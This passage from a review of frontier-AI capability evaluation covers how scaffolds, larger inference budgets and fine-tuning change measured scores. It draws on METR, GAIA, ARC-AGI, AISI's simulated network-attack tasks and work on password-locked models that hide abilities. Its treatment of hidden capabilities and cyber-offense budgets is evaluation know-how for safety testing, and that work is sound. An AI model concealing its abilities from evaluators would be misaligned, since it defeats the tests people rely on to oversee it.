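METR's result doesn't rule out a moderate advantage. The researcher thought that small changes to the setup, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might help somewhat. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex, might also do better there than the ordinary model. METR doubted that this would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter to someone forecasting AI progress. However, METR's earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement.

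### A larger effect on GAIA

Starace found much larger differences in the June 2026 experiment on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Starace gave each combination of model and scaffold three attempts at each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions from the test. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

ReAct served as the baseline. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model split the question into parts, worked on each part with tools, and then reviewed the progress to decide whether to revise or stop. Triframe instead rates actions before carrying them out. In the third scaffold, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a complete plan without any tools, and a fresh copy of the model carried it out.

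The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. The first two columns exclude the runs spoiled by the software fault, and the last column includes them as failures. The fault affected only the Claude models.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, spoiled runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
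| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, listed here from weakest to strongest, the gap shrank with capability on the easier questions once the spoiled runs were removed. On the harder questions, the gap was about as large for Opus as for Haiku. GPT-5.5 had a small gap on both sets, so capability alone doesn't determine how much a scaffold matters.

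Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, but the difference in tools may explain much of this gap. ReAct used a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical analysis, those two scaffolds improved Opus's results by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the gap is between ReAct and them.

The fault occurred when Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's own software library could not read. It mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures understates how well the planning scaffolds perform, but excluding them may overstate it if the questions that triggered the fault were harder than average. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

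Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to limit costs, although the original plan was to use it. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may replace some of the thinking the model would have done in reasoning mode. Most people leave reasoning on when they give a frontier model a hard question, so the gaps might be smaller for them.

Gemini's results avoid two of these problems, because the fault didn't affect it and its two planning scaffolds had the same tools. On the harder questions it scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater, an 11-point difference due only to how the steps were arranged. Planner-then-executor was the best scaffold for Gemini, but on the easier questions it was the worst for Haiku, whose accuracy fell to 22.6%. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a scaffold suited to one model will suit another.

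The planning scaffolds outperformed ReAct without using more compute. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor, and it also wrote the most text. Some of the extra calls may come from its use of the browser, which takes several steps to do what a search tool does in one. When a tool call failed partway through, the agent still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct and in more than half with either planning scaffold, though Starace could not establish why.

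### What outside teams got from released models

#### Checking proofs with the model that wrote them

In July 2025, MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the most promising one for human graders. It scored 31.6%, too low for a bronze medal. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports correct solutions to five of the six problems from the same model, which it gives as an accuracy of about 85.7%. The pipeline used only prompts and a program that passed text between calls to the model, with no web search, code or other tools.

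Their pipeline works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to put rigour ahead of reaching a final answer and to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. With a different prompt, the same model acts as a verifier. It goes through the solution step by step and lists every problem, separating errors that break the argument from steps that merely need more justification.
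4. The model can review this list and remove complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution, which then goes back to the verifier.

The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times, and rejects it if serious problems persist. Repeated checks help because a verifier that misses an error once may catch it the next time. Huang and Yang observed that the verifier seldom missed a serious error and sometimes flagged steps that mathematicians would accept, but they did not measure its accuracy.

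The first solutions were mostly poor, partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 32,768 thinking tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first attempt. The second step gave it another 32,768 tokens, so some of the improvement came from extra inference compute rather than from checking. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure repeatedly to obtain a correct solution, so the two scores don't reflect equal compute, although the baseline already used 32 attempts per problem. The same pipeline also solved five problems with each of Grok-4 and GPT-5, whose baseline scores were 21.4% and 38.1%.

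A later test is better evidence, because MathArena ran the pipeline itself on a competition held after Huang and Yang published their code. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline. The pipeline would have moved it from 92nd place to third among 434 human competitors.

#### Puzzles that come with their own checks

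ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. In a refinement loop, the model proposes a rule, the system tests it on the examples, and the model uses the errors to try again before submitting an answer. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, verified a refinement loop that the startup Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

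The next benchmark in the series, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), produced a larger gap without the extra cost. It uses simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Humans could solve all of them, but frontier models scored below 1% at launch in March. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the models' difficulty to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as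 much text.

An outside team, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), got a much higher score with the same model using a scaffold called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write a program that simulates the game, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and plan its moves using the simulation. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. That figure is somewhat generous, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score. Scaffold designers can also study the public games in advance. But a few reruns can't account for the 82-point rise.

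OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for a low score, but ARC Prize found the same pattern when it tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second scaffold, the provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
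|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. The runs were also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, the full set of games cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without. Unlike Poetiq's system, the adapter improved the score by letting the model reuse work it had already done.

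### Do new models absorb the gains of old scaffolds?

After verifying Poetiq's result, ARC Prize predicted that general improvements of this kind would move "behind the API", meaning developers would build them into the models and services they sell. A new model would then match an old model with a scaffold.

That happened within weeks on ARC-AGI-2. According to figures that IntuitionLabs collected from OpenAI's documents, GPT-5.2 by itself scored between 52.9% and 54.2% in December 2025, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's system. But the system helped the new model too. The Decoder reports that Poetiq reached 75% with GPT-5.2, without any adjustments for that model. The gain of more than 20 points was close to the 23 points that the system had added to Gemini 3 Pro, though the comparison is loose because the 75% does not come from ARC Prize's semi-private questions.

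Some teams have found that they now need less scaffolding. Tufa Labs, a winner in the first stage of the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3, used a lightweight scaffold in which the model writes its own code. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and their ability to handle images, and found that hand-crafted tools made results worse. A tool that helps a weak model can keep a stronger one from choosing a better method.

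Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem also suggests that models can outgrow a specialised scaffold. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents then moved to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. It maps which statements depend on which others, so that agents can see what to prove next, and describes each statement in ordinary language so that they can find and reuse it. Dozens of agents finished the proof there in 11 days, with occasional high-level directions from Peng, who is now at Anthropic.

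Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second attempt without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. A thousand agents running an early version of a newer model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first attempt, and their proof was a seventh as long.

This was an easier job than the original. The agents received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 proved lemmas from the first project. There were also far more agents than in that project. They still had a scaffold, in which a lead agent assigned work and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The newer model didn't need software designed for formal mathematics, but a thousand agents might still have needed some means of coordination. Because Anthropic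 was using its own unreleased models, the experiment is also weak evidence of what outsiders could achieve.

Absorption can make a model more dependent on the right scaffold. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning in the conversation and sells them in products that do the same. A neutral scaffold that discards this reasoning therefore puts the model in conditions it was not trained for. The problem persists in newer models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with the provider adapter.

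### Why some gains are small and others large

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies started with scaffolds of different quality, and fixing a poor scaffold can help far more than refining a good one. METR compared competent scaffolds in 2026 and found little difference between them. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, the standard scaffold did not provide something that the model had learned to rely on, and restoring it produced a huge gain. METR saw a smaller effect of this kind in 2024, when its own simple loop beat AutoGPT.

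Large gains are also more likely when a system can check whether its answer is wrong. Poetiq's system could test a rule on solved examples, and Schema could compare its predictions with the next frame of the game. METR left some well-known search scaffolds out of its 2024 study because they need feedback on each submission, which its tasks did not allow. Huang and Yang show that a model can sometimes give useful feedback on its own work, but written proofs suit this unusually well because each step must follow from earlier ones. Business plans and medical opinions are harder to check this way.

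The most successful scaffolds also tend to be specialised. ARC Prize described the refinement systems of 2025 as specific to their domains, whereas METR needs one scaffold that works across dozens of kinds of task. A technique that adds 20 points on one kind of task may add almost nothing to the average across all of them. This matters for safety because someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to succeed at only one kind of task and can build a scaffold for it.

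Extra compute accounts for part of the improvement in Poetiq's system and in Huang and Yang's pipeline. It can't explain the gains from the provider adapter, which used less compute.

As in the 2023 review, selective reporting probably makes the published gains larger than the typical gain. METR, by contrast, set out to compare particular products and reported the results whether or not they showed a gain. For a broad set of tasks and a scaffold that already suits the model, METR's small differences are the better guide to what another general scaffold would add. The larger gains show how far a score can fall below what the model would achieve with a scaffold that suits it better or is built for the particular task.

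Evaluators can easily check for the first of these problems. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether the score changes. ARC Prize now publishes results from both its standard scaffold and the provider adapter, because comparing models under equal conditions and measuring what each can do with its developer's own features require different tests.

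## How much more can a model do with a larger computing budget per task?

Huang and Yang's pipeline for Olympiad proofs used extra inference compute in two ways. It gave the model more tokens to improve each proof, and it started over when a proof failed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls these serial and parallel compute. Serial compute goes into one long attempt, in which a model can explore, notice its mistakes and fix them. Parallel compute goes into several shorter attempts, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

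A budget of 10 million tokens could cover one long run or ten runs of a million tokens each. If the task takes at least 3 million tokens, all ten short runs will fail. But if the model often commits to a bad approach early, ten short runs may work better.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, so it fails all of *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

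1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, because the chance of failing all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With ten attempts, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who made a single attempt would probably record a zero.

The 5% has to be the model's chance of success on that particular task, not its average over a benchmark. Suppose the model has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others. Its average is still 5%, but with 50 attempts per task it would solve just under half of the benchmark, not 92%. Any variation in the chance of success between tasks makes the true figure lower than the average implies. Evaluators therefore need several attempts at every task before they can use the formula.

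### Picking out the right answer

The 92% is only the chance that the 50 answers include a right one. On average, 47 or 48 of the 50 are wrong, so a right answer is of little use unless a verifier can find it. Checking is easy in many security tests, because a successful attack reveals text that the evaluators hid. Programmers can often run tests on their code, and a computer can check a formal proof, but a lawyer with 50 drafts of a legal argument has no such check.

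Even a fairly good verifier may accept too many wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If 5% of a model's 1,000 attempts are right, the verifier would accept 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would be right only about half the time. More attempts make it almost certain that the verifier will accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

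Majority voting needs no verifier, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its mistakes are all different, voting will almost always pick the right answer. But if the model is right 5% of the time and makes one particular mistake 20% of the time, then in 50 attempts the right answer appears two or three times and the mistake appears about ten times, so the mistake wins the vote. Extra attempts then make the wrong result more certain. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, such as numbers, so it is poorly suited to programs, because two that both work are rarely identical.

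Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. McFadyen and colleagues used it to compare serial and parallel compute. Pass@k is a fair measure of usable ability where a reliable verifier exists. Without one, it shows how much a model could achieve if someone found a way to recognise its good answers.

### How scores rise with the budget

AISI published its first results on large budgets in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. It allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular, a security company that ran parallel tests, allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Larger budgets had seldom helped earlier models, which lost track of their work or could not recover from failures. The newest models, from November 2025, benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. For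 about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If that trend continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. So a large budget can reveal a lot of ability, but each further gain of the same size takes many more tokens than the last. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

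In July, AISI found that the latest models did even better on its cyber tasks with more than 100 million tokens. It also extended the work to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions, performance improved by about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. These are probably relative increases rather than percentage points, because the detailed paper by McFadyen and colleagues gives an average gain of only 11.9 points on HLE over a wider range of budgets.

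The paper also gives a figure for software that is much smaller than the 25%, because its baseline is the largest budgets that published evaluations already use. The gains below are averages over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
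| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software results differ more than they seem to. TerminalBench's budget grew by only about a third, so its 1.3-point gain works out to roughly nine points per tenfold increase, and all six models were still improving when the test stopped. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives about one point per tenfold increase, so most of the benefit had already come at lower budgets. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 gained little when its budget rose from 8 million tokens to 32 million, which also suggests that scores on some software tests level off. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

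Newer models usually benefited more from large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues had each model attempt each task five times in each feedback condition, and counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two attempts succeeded. Newer models had more tasks within reach on every benchmark in this analysis, and they solved those tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench. They did not consistently use fewer tokens. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

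### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the number of tokens agents needed to complete a task with the time a skilled human would take. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. For each task, AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens, so that wasteful runs would not distort the comparison. The number of tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0.

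A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if the power is 1, and about five times as many if it is 0.7. A tenfold increase in the budget would therefore allow tasks 10 to 27 times as long, if the model were otherwise able to do them. Because longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, which lowers estimates of the model's time horizon.

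AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are only a rough guide, because they imply that an hour-long task needs about a thousand times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while the fitted relationship implies at most 60 times as many.

The relationship includes only tasks that some agent solved within its token budget. This excludes long tasks that needed more tokens, which could make token use appear to rise more slowly than it does. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, and AISI has tested the relationship only in software and cybersecurity.

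The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, shows how the budget affects performance on a single long task. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million when AISI first tested it. That version failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a newer version of the model later completed both simulations, but the budget alone doesn't explain the change because the two versions differed.

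### Where feedback is weak

More compute made almost no difference on HealthBench, where models answer health questions and a second model scores the answers against criteria written by doctors. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. A model can't check its answer to a medical question this way, and it may lack the relevant knowledge, which more thinking would not supply.

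To measure the effect of feedback, McFadyen and colleagues tested models with and without being told whether an answer was right. On HLE, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without), perhaps because a coding agent can learn a lot by running the code. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on the final success rate.

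Some of the gain on HLE may come from guessing. Models made many short attempts at each question and needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the benefit. If a model is told when an answer is right, it can stop at a lucky guess. This would help with a task like trying passwords, but not with an unanswered question in history, where nothing confirms a correct guess.

Even the results without feedback are somewhat inflated, because the main analysis scored each model on its best submission. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The change made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct solution once they had found it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the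 loss on some benchmarks.

Many failed runs also ended before the tokens ran out. The test software stopped a run when a model submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. At least 92% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended this way. Because the models were already repeating their answers, a larger budget for the same run would probably not have helped. On TerminalBench, by contrast, more than a third of the unsolved runs used all their tokens.

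### One long run or ten short ones at the same cost

A model that keeps repeating itself might do better if it started afresh. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by comparing one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth as many tokens. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
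|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Separate attempts helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where a new attempt takes little compute. On the other benchmarks, the model has to build something over many steps, and ten runs were better only when each had enough tokens to make progress. The HealthBench result also shows why pass@k needs careful interpretation. The ten runs produced a good answer far more often, but a patient who received ten pieces of advice would not know which one best met the doctors' criteria.

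Newer models gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. They had become better at using a long run, and splitting the budget made each run too short to benefit fully from that improvement.

Long runs are still not always better. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studies open-ended tasks, where a solution can keep improving instead of being simply right or wrong. It rates solutions on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rank players by their results against one another, and tracks how the rating grows with tokens. Agents improved quickly at first and then more slowly, until a long run gave worse results than independent attempts with the same number of tokens. Human contestants in past competitions, by contrast, improved at an increasing rate as they spent more effort. The paper uses the point where an agent's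 progress slows to decide how to divide compute among several sessions. This suggests testing with both long runs and fresh starts, because the better choice depends on the task and the model.

### Gains beyond the budgets used in training

How a developer trained a model may affect whether a performance curve that has leveled off could rise again, and how far a rising curve will go. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay from the research group Forethought, Tillman (2026) considers a model that wrote at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning on any task during training. Extra tokens might help the model only up to that amount, or it might keep improving with a million or a billion tokens. Tillman calls the second possibility compute extrapolation.

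Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 stopped improving once they used about as much computing per task as they had in training. Developers seem to have begun to learn how to get models to improve beyond that point only in the year before the essay appeared, and perhaps only in some fields. This is probably easiest in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check whether it is making progress.

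A single very long training task could make the training limit look higher than it effectively was. Tillman therefore defines the limit, *N*, so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used no more than *N*. The essay proposes two measurements. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising, so a model that improves up to 20*N* has a ceiling of 20. The slope is the gain beyond *N* divided by the gain that the trend up to *N* predicts. If that trend predicts a rise from 50% to 60% when compute goes from *N* to 10*N*, and the model reaches 55%, the slope is 0.5.

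If gains stop at *N*, a tester can in principle measure everything that longer runs would add by raising the budget until the score levels off. If gains continue past *N*, a test at the largest budget the tester can afford may not show what a richer user could do, or what an ordinary user could do once prices fall. The tester then has to estimate the rest of the curve from cheaper runs, and AISI is working on methods for this. Tillman concludes that compute extrapolation makes tests for dangerous capabilities much harder.

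Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of model they are testing, because developers don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training. Starting in November 2025, AISI saw newer models benefit from much larger budgets, which fits Tillman's timing. But those models may simply have been trained on longer tasks. A developer could settle the question by telling evaluators the value of *N*, which would also help them choose a budget.

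When a model's performance curve is flat beyond *N* in a single run, more compute can still help if the user has a good verifier. The user can run separate attempts that each stay below *N*, and the formula for repeated attempts applies to them.

### Testing many models many times

Parallel attempts can come from different models. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much benchmarks miss when they report a single run of a single model. The researchers ran each of 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks covering programming, reasoning, medicine and other fields. Most of them work at Martian, a company that develops software for choosing between models, so they have an interest in showing that the choice matters.

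They first considered a perfect selector, which would send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. It would have to know the models' strengths but would not see their answers. Its error rate was on average 54% lower than that of the best single model on each benchmark.

Calculating that figure requires a correction for luck. Suppose that all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering some question correctly and each tries it ten times. On average, the luckiest model will get it right about eight times. A careless analyst would conclude that choosing that model gives 80% accuracy, but its true rate is still 50%, the same as the others'. The error shrinks with more runs, so Fowler and colleagues measured how the estimate fell as they added runs and extrapolated to an unlimited number. As a check, they built a statistical model of how difficult each question was and how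 good each AI model was at each topic.

The correction lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%, although it removed 4.5 points on one programming benchmark. It had a larger effect on the estimated cost, raising it from 5.4 to 8.3 cents per question. The extrapolation is uncertain because the researchers' simulations needed about 50 runs for the simple pattern to hold, and they had only ten.

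Fowler and colleagues then let a perfect judge see the answers before choosing. If model *l* has a probability *π*ₗ of answering correctly, and each model makes *k* attempts, the chance that at least one answer is right is:

1 − ∏ₗ (1 − *π*ₗ)^*k*

This is the earlier formula with the chances of failure multiplied across models as well as attempts. The error rate fell by 66% with one answer from each model and by 82% with ten answers from each (210 per question).

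The paper's subtitle misleadingly describes this result as benchmarks missing 82% of model performance. The 82% is the reduction in errors, averaged over benchmarks. On some, the best model already scored above 95%, so fixing the few remaining mistakes counted as a 100% reduction. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 95.2%, which removes about 73% of the errors overall. The average cost per question rose about 55-fold, from 17 cents to $9.34, excluding the judge, which the calculation assumes is free and always correct.

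Lucky guesses inflate the result too. One answer from each model was enough to reach 100% on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, but 21 random guesses would include the right option more than 99% of the time. To pick out that option, the judge would need enough knowledge of the science to answer the question itself.

Programming tasks are better evidence, because a program that passes a good set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 74.2%, but the cost per task rose from $2.61 to about $123. A selector that couldn't see the answers reached only 49.0%, so most of the gain required both many attempts and a way to check them.

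### What large-budget tests cost

A single run is often still cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to about $20, except for a few hard tasks that cost close to $100. The total cost becomes large because evaluators need to run many tasks, several times each, for every new model.

Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that runs with a small budget cost $2 and succeed 5% of the time, so each success costs $40. With a larger budget, runs might cost $10 and succeed half the time, so each success costs $20. If a $20 run succeeds only 55% of the time, the cost per success rises again to about $36. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their hard tasks.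 The budget with the lowest cost per success is economical for someone who wants results, but it can be too low for a safety test, because some tasks may be solvable only with a larger one.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. The compute a model needs may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same work, or models may be doing larger jobs that would also cost more if people did them. A high bill for tokens therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming expensive to use. A $60 run that replaces 20 hours of expert work is cheap, even though it costs far more than a chatbot's answer.

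Prices also fall after the test. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that testers must pay a lot to see a new ability early, even though it may soon be cheap for everyone to use. If they wait until the test is affordable, they have less time to prepare.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that testers need many runs to measure average performance. To find the best an agent can do, though, it may be better to give a few runs ample resources and help the agent past incidental obstacles such as a failed server or a CAPTCHA.

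For tests that do need many runs, AISI released a tool called optstop in August 2026. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes how it works. Evaluators normally decide in advance how often to repeat every task, which wastes runs on tasks with clear results and may leave too few for uncertain ones. Optstop instead tracks a credible interval, the range in which the model's true performance probably lies, for each task and for groups of tasks. It stops when the interval is narrow enough or when further runs no longer change it. Otherwise, the test continues to its planned end.

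AISI tested optstop on public benchmarks with three types of scoring and three levels of performance. It cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without materially changing the scores. The tests included mathematics problems, science questions and writing tasks, but no agent runs of 50 million tokens. The reduction would be smaller for an evaluator who had planned fewer repetitions.

Optstop reduces the number of runs but doesn't show whether each run was long enough. Ten runs that all fail at a million tokens can give a precise score for that budget, even if the model would succeed at 10 million. An evaluator could use the compute this saves for longer runs.

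Early stopping is riskiest when a model succeeds very rarely, so optstop requests more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

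## Does fine-tuning bring out an ability or create one?

A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will fail most tests of it. Fine-tuning can make that rare success reliable, and it can also teach a model something it could not do at all. Both changes can start from a score near zero, so evaluators can't distinguish them by the score alone, but the difference matters for safety. Someone with little data or money may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, but to create a new one they have to supply what the model lacks.

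### What it means to have an ability without showing it

*What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts an old idea in philosophy, that people have an ability if they would succeed on trying. On this account, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A low score can then mean that the model tried and failed, or that the test never got it to try. The second explanation largely accounts for text-davinci-002's low arithmetic scores, since adding one sentence to the prompt raised them.

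Evaluators can't observe whether a model is trying. They can only use methods that tend to make it try, such as rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. This makes the account hard to apply, because enough training could teach a large network almost anything. If every ability a model would show after any amount of fine-tuning counted as one it already has, even an untrained network would have nearly all of them. The account needs a limit on how much help an evaluator may give.

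Researchers have drawn that limit in different places. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French-English dictionary is not. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also allows steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. It calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

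These definitions misclassify an important kind of ability, one that no known prompt reveals but that ten training examples would. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) avoids the problem by defining capability as the probability of success within a fixed computing budget. If that probability is below a very low threshold, success is practically impossible, and if it is above a higher threshold, the model is reliable. Much of the disagreement about fine-tuning concerns tasks for which the probability falls between the two thresholds.

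### Measuring how much a model had to learn

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to separate eliciting an ability from teaching one by measuring how many bits of information a model takes from its training data. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and three bits among eight.

Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Both have the same training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using a code based on the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so likely answers take fewer bits than unlikely ones. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in the same way, which usually reduces the number of bits needed for later answers.

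The excess description length (EDL) is the total cost of sending the answers, minus what the same number of new answers would cost once training is complete:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the *i*th answer just before it trains on that answer, *n* is the number of training examples, and *L* is the fully trained model's average loss per answer on new questions. The subtraction removes whatever the trained model still can't predict. The remainder is the information the model learned and can use on new questions. If the answers are random, the model may memorise all of them, but its loss on new answers stays the same and the expected EDL is zero.

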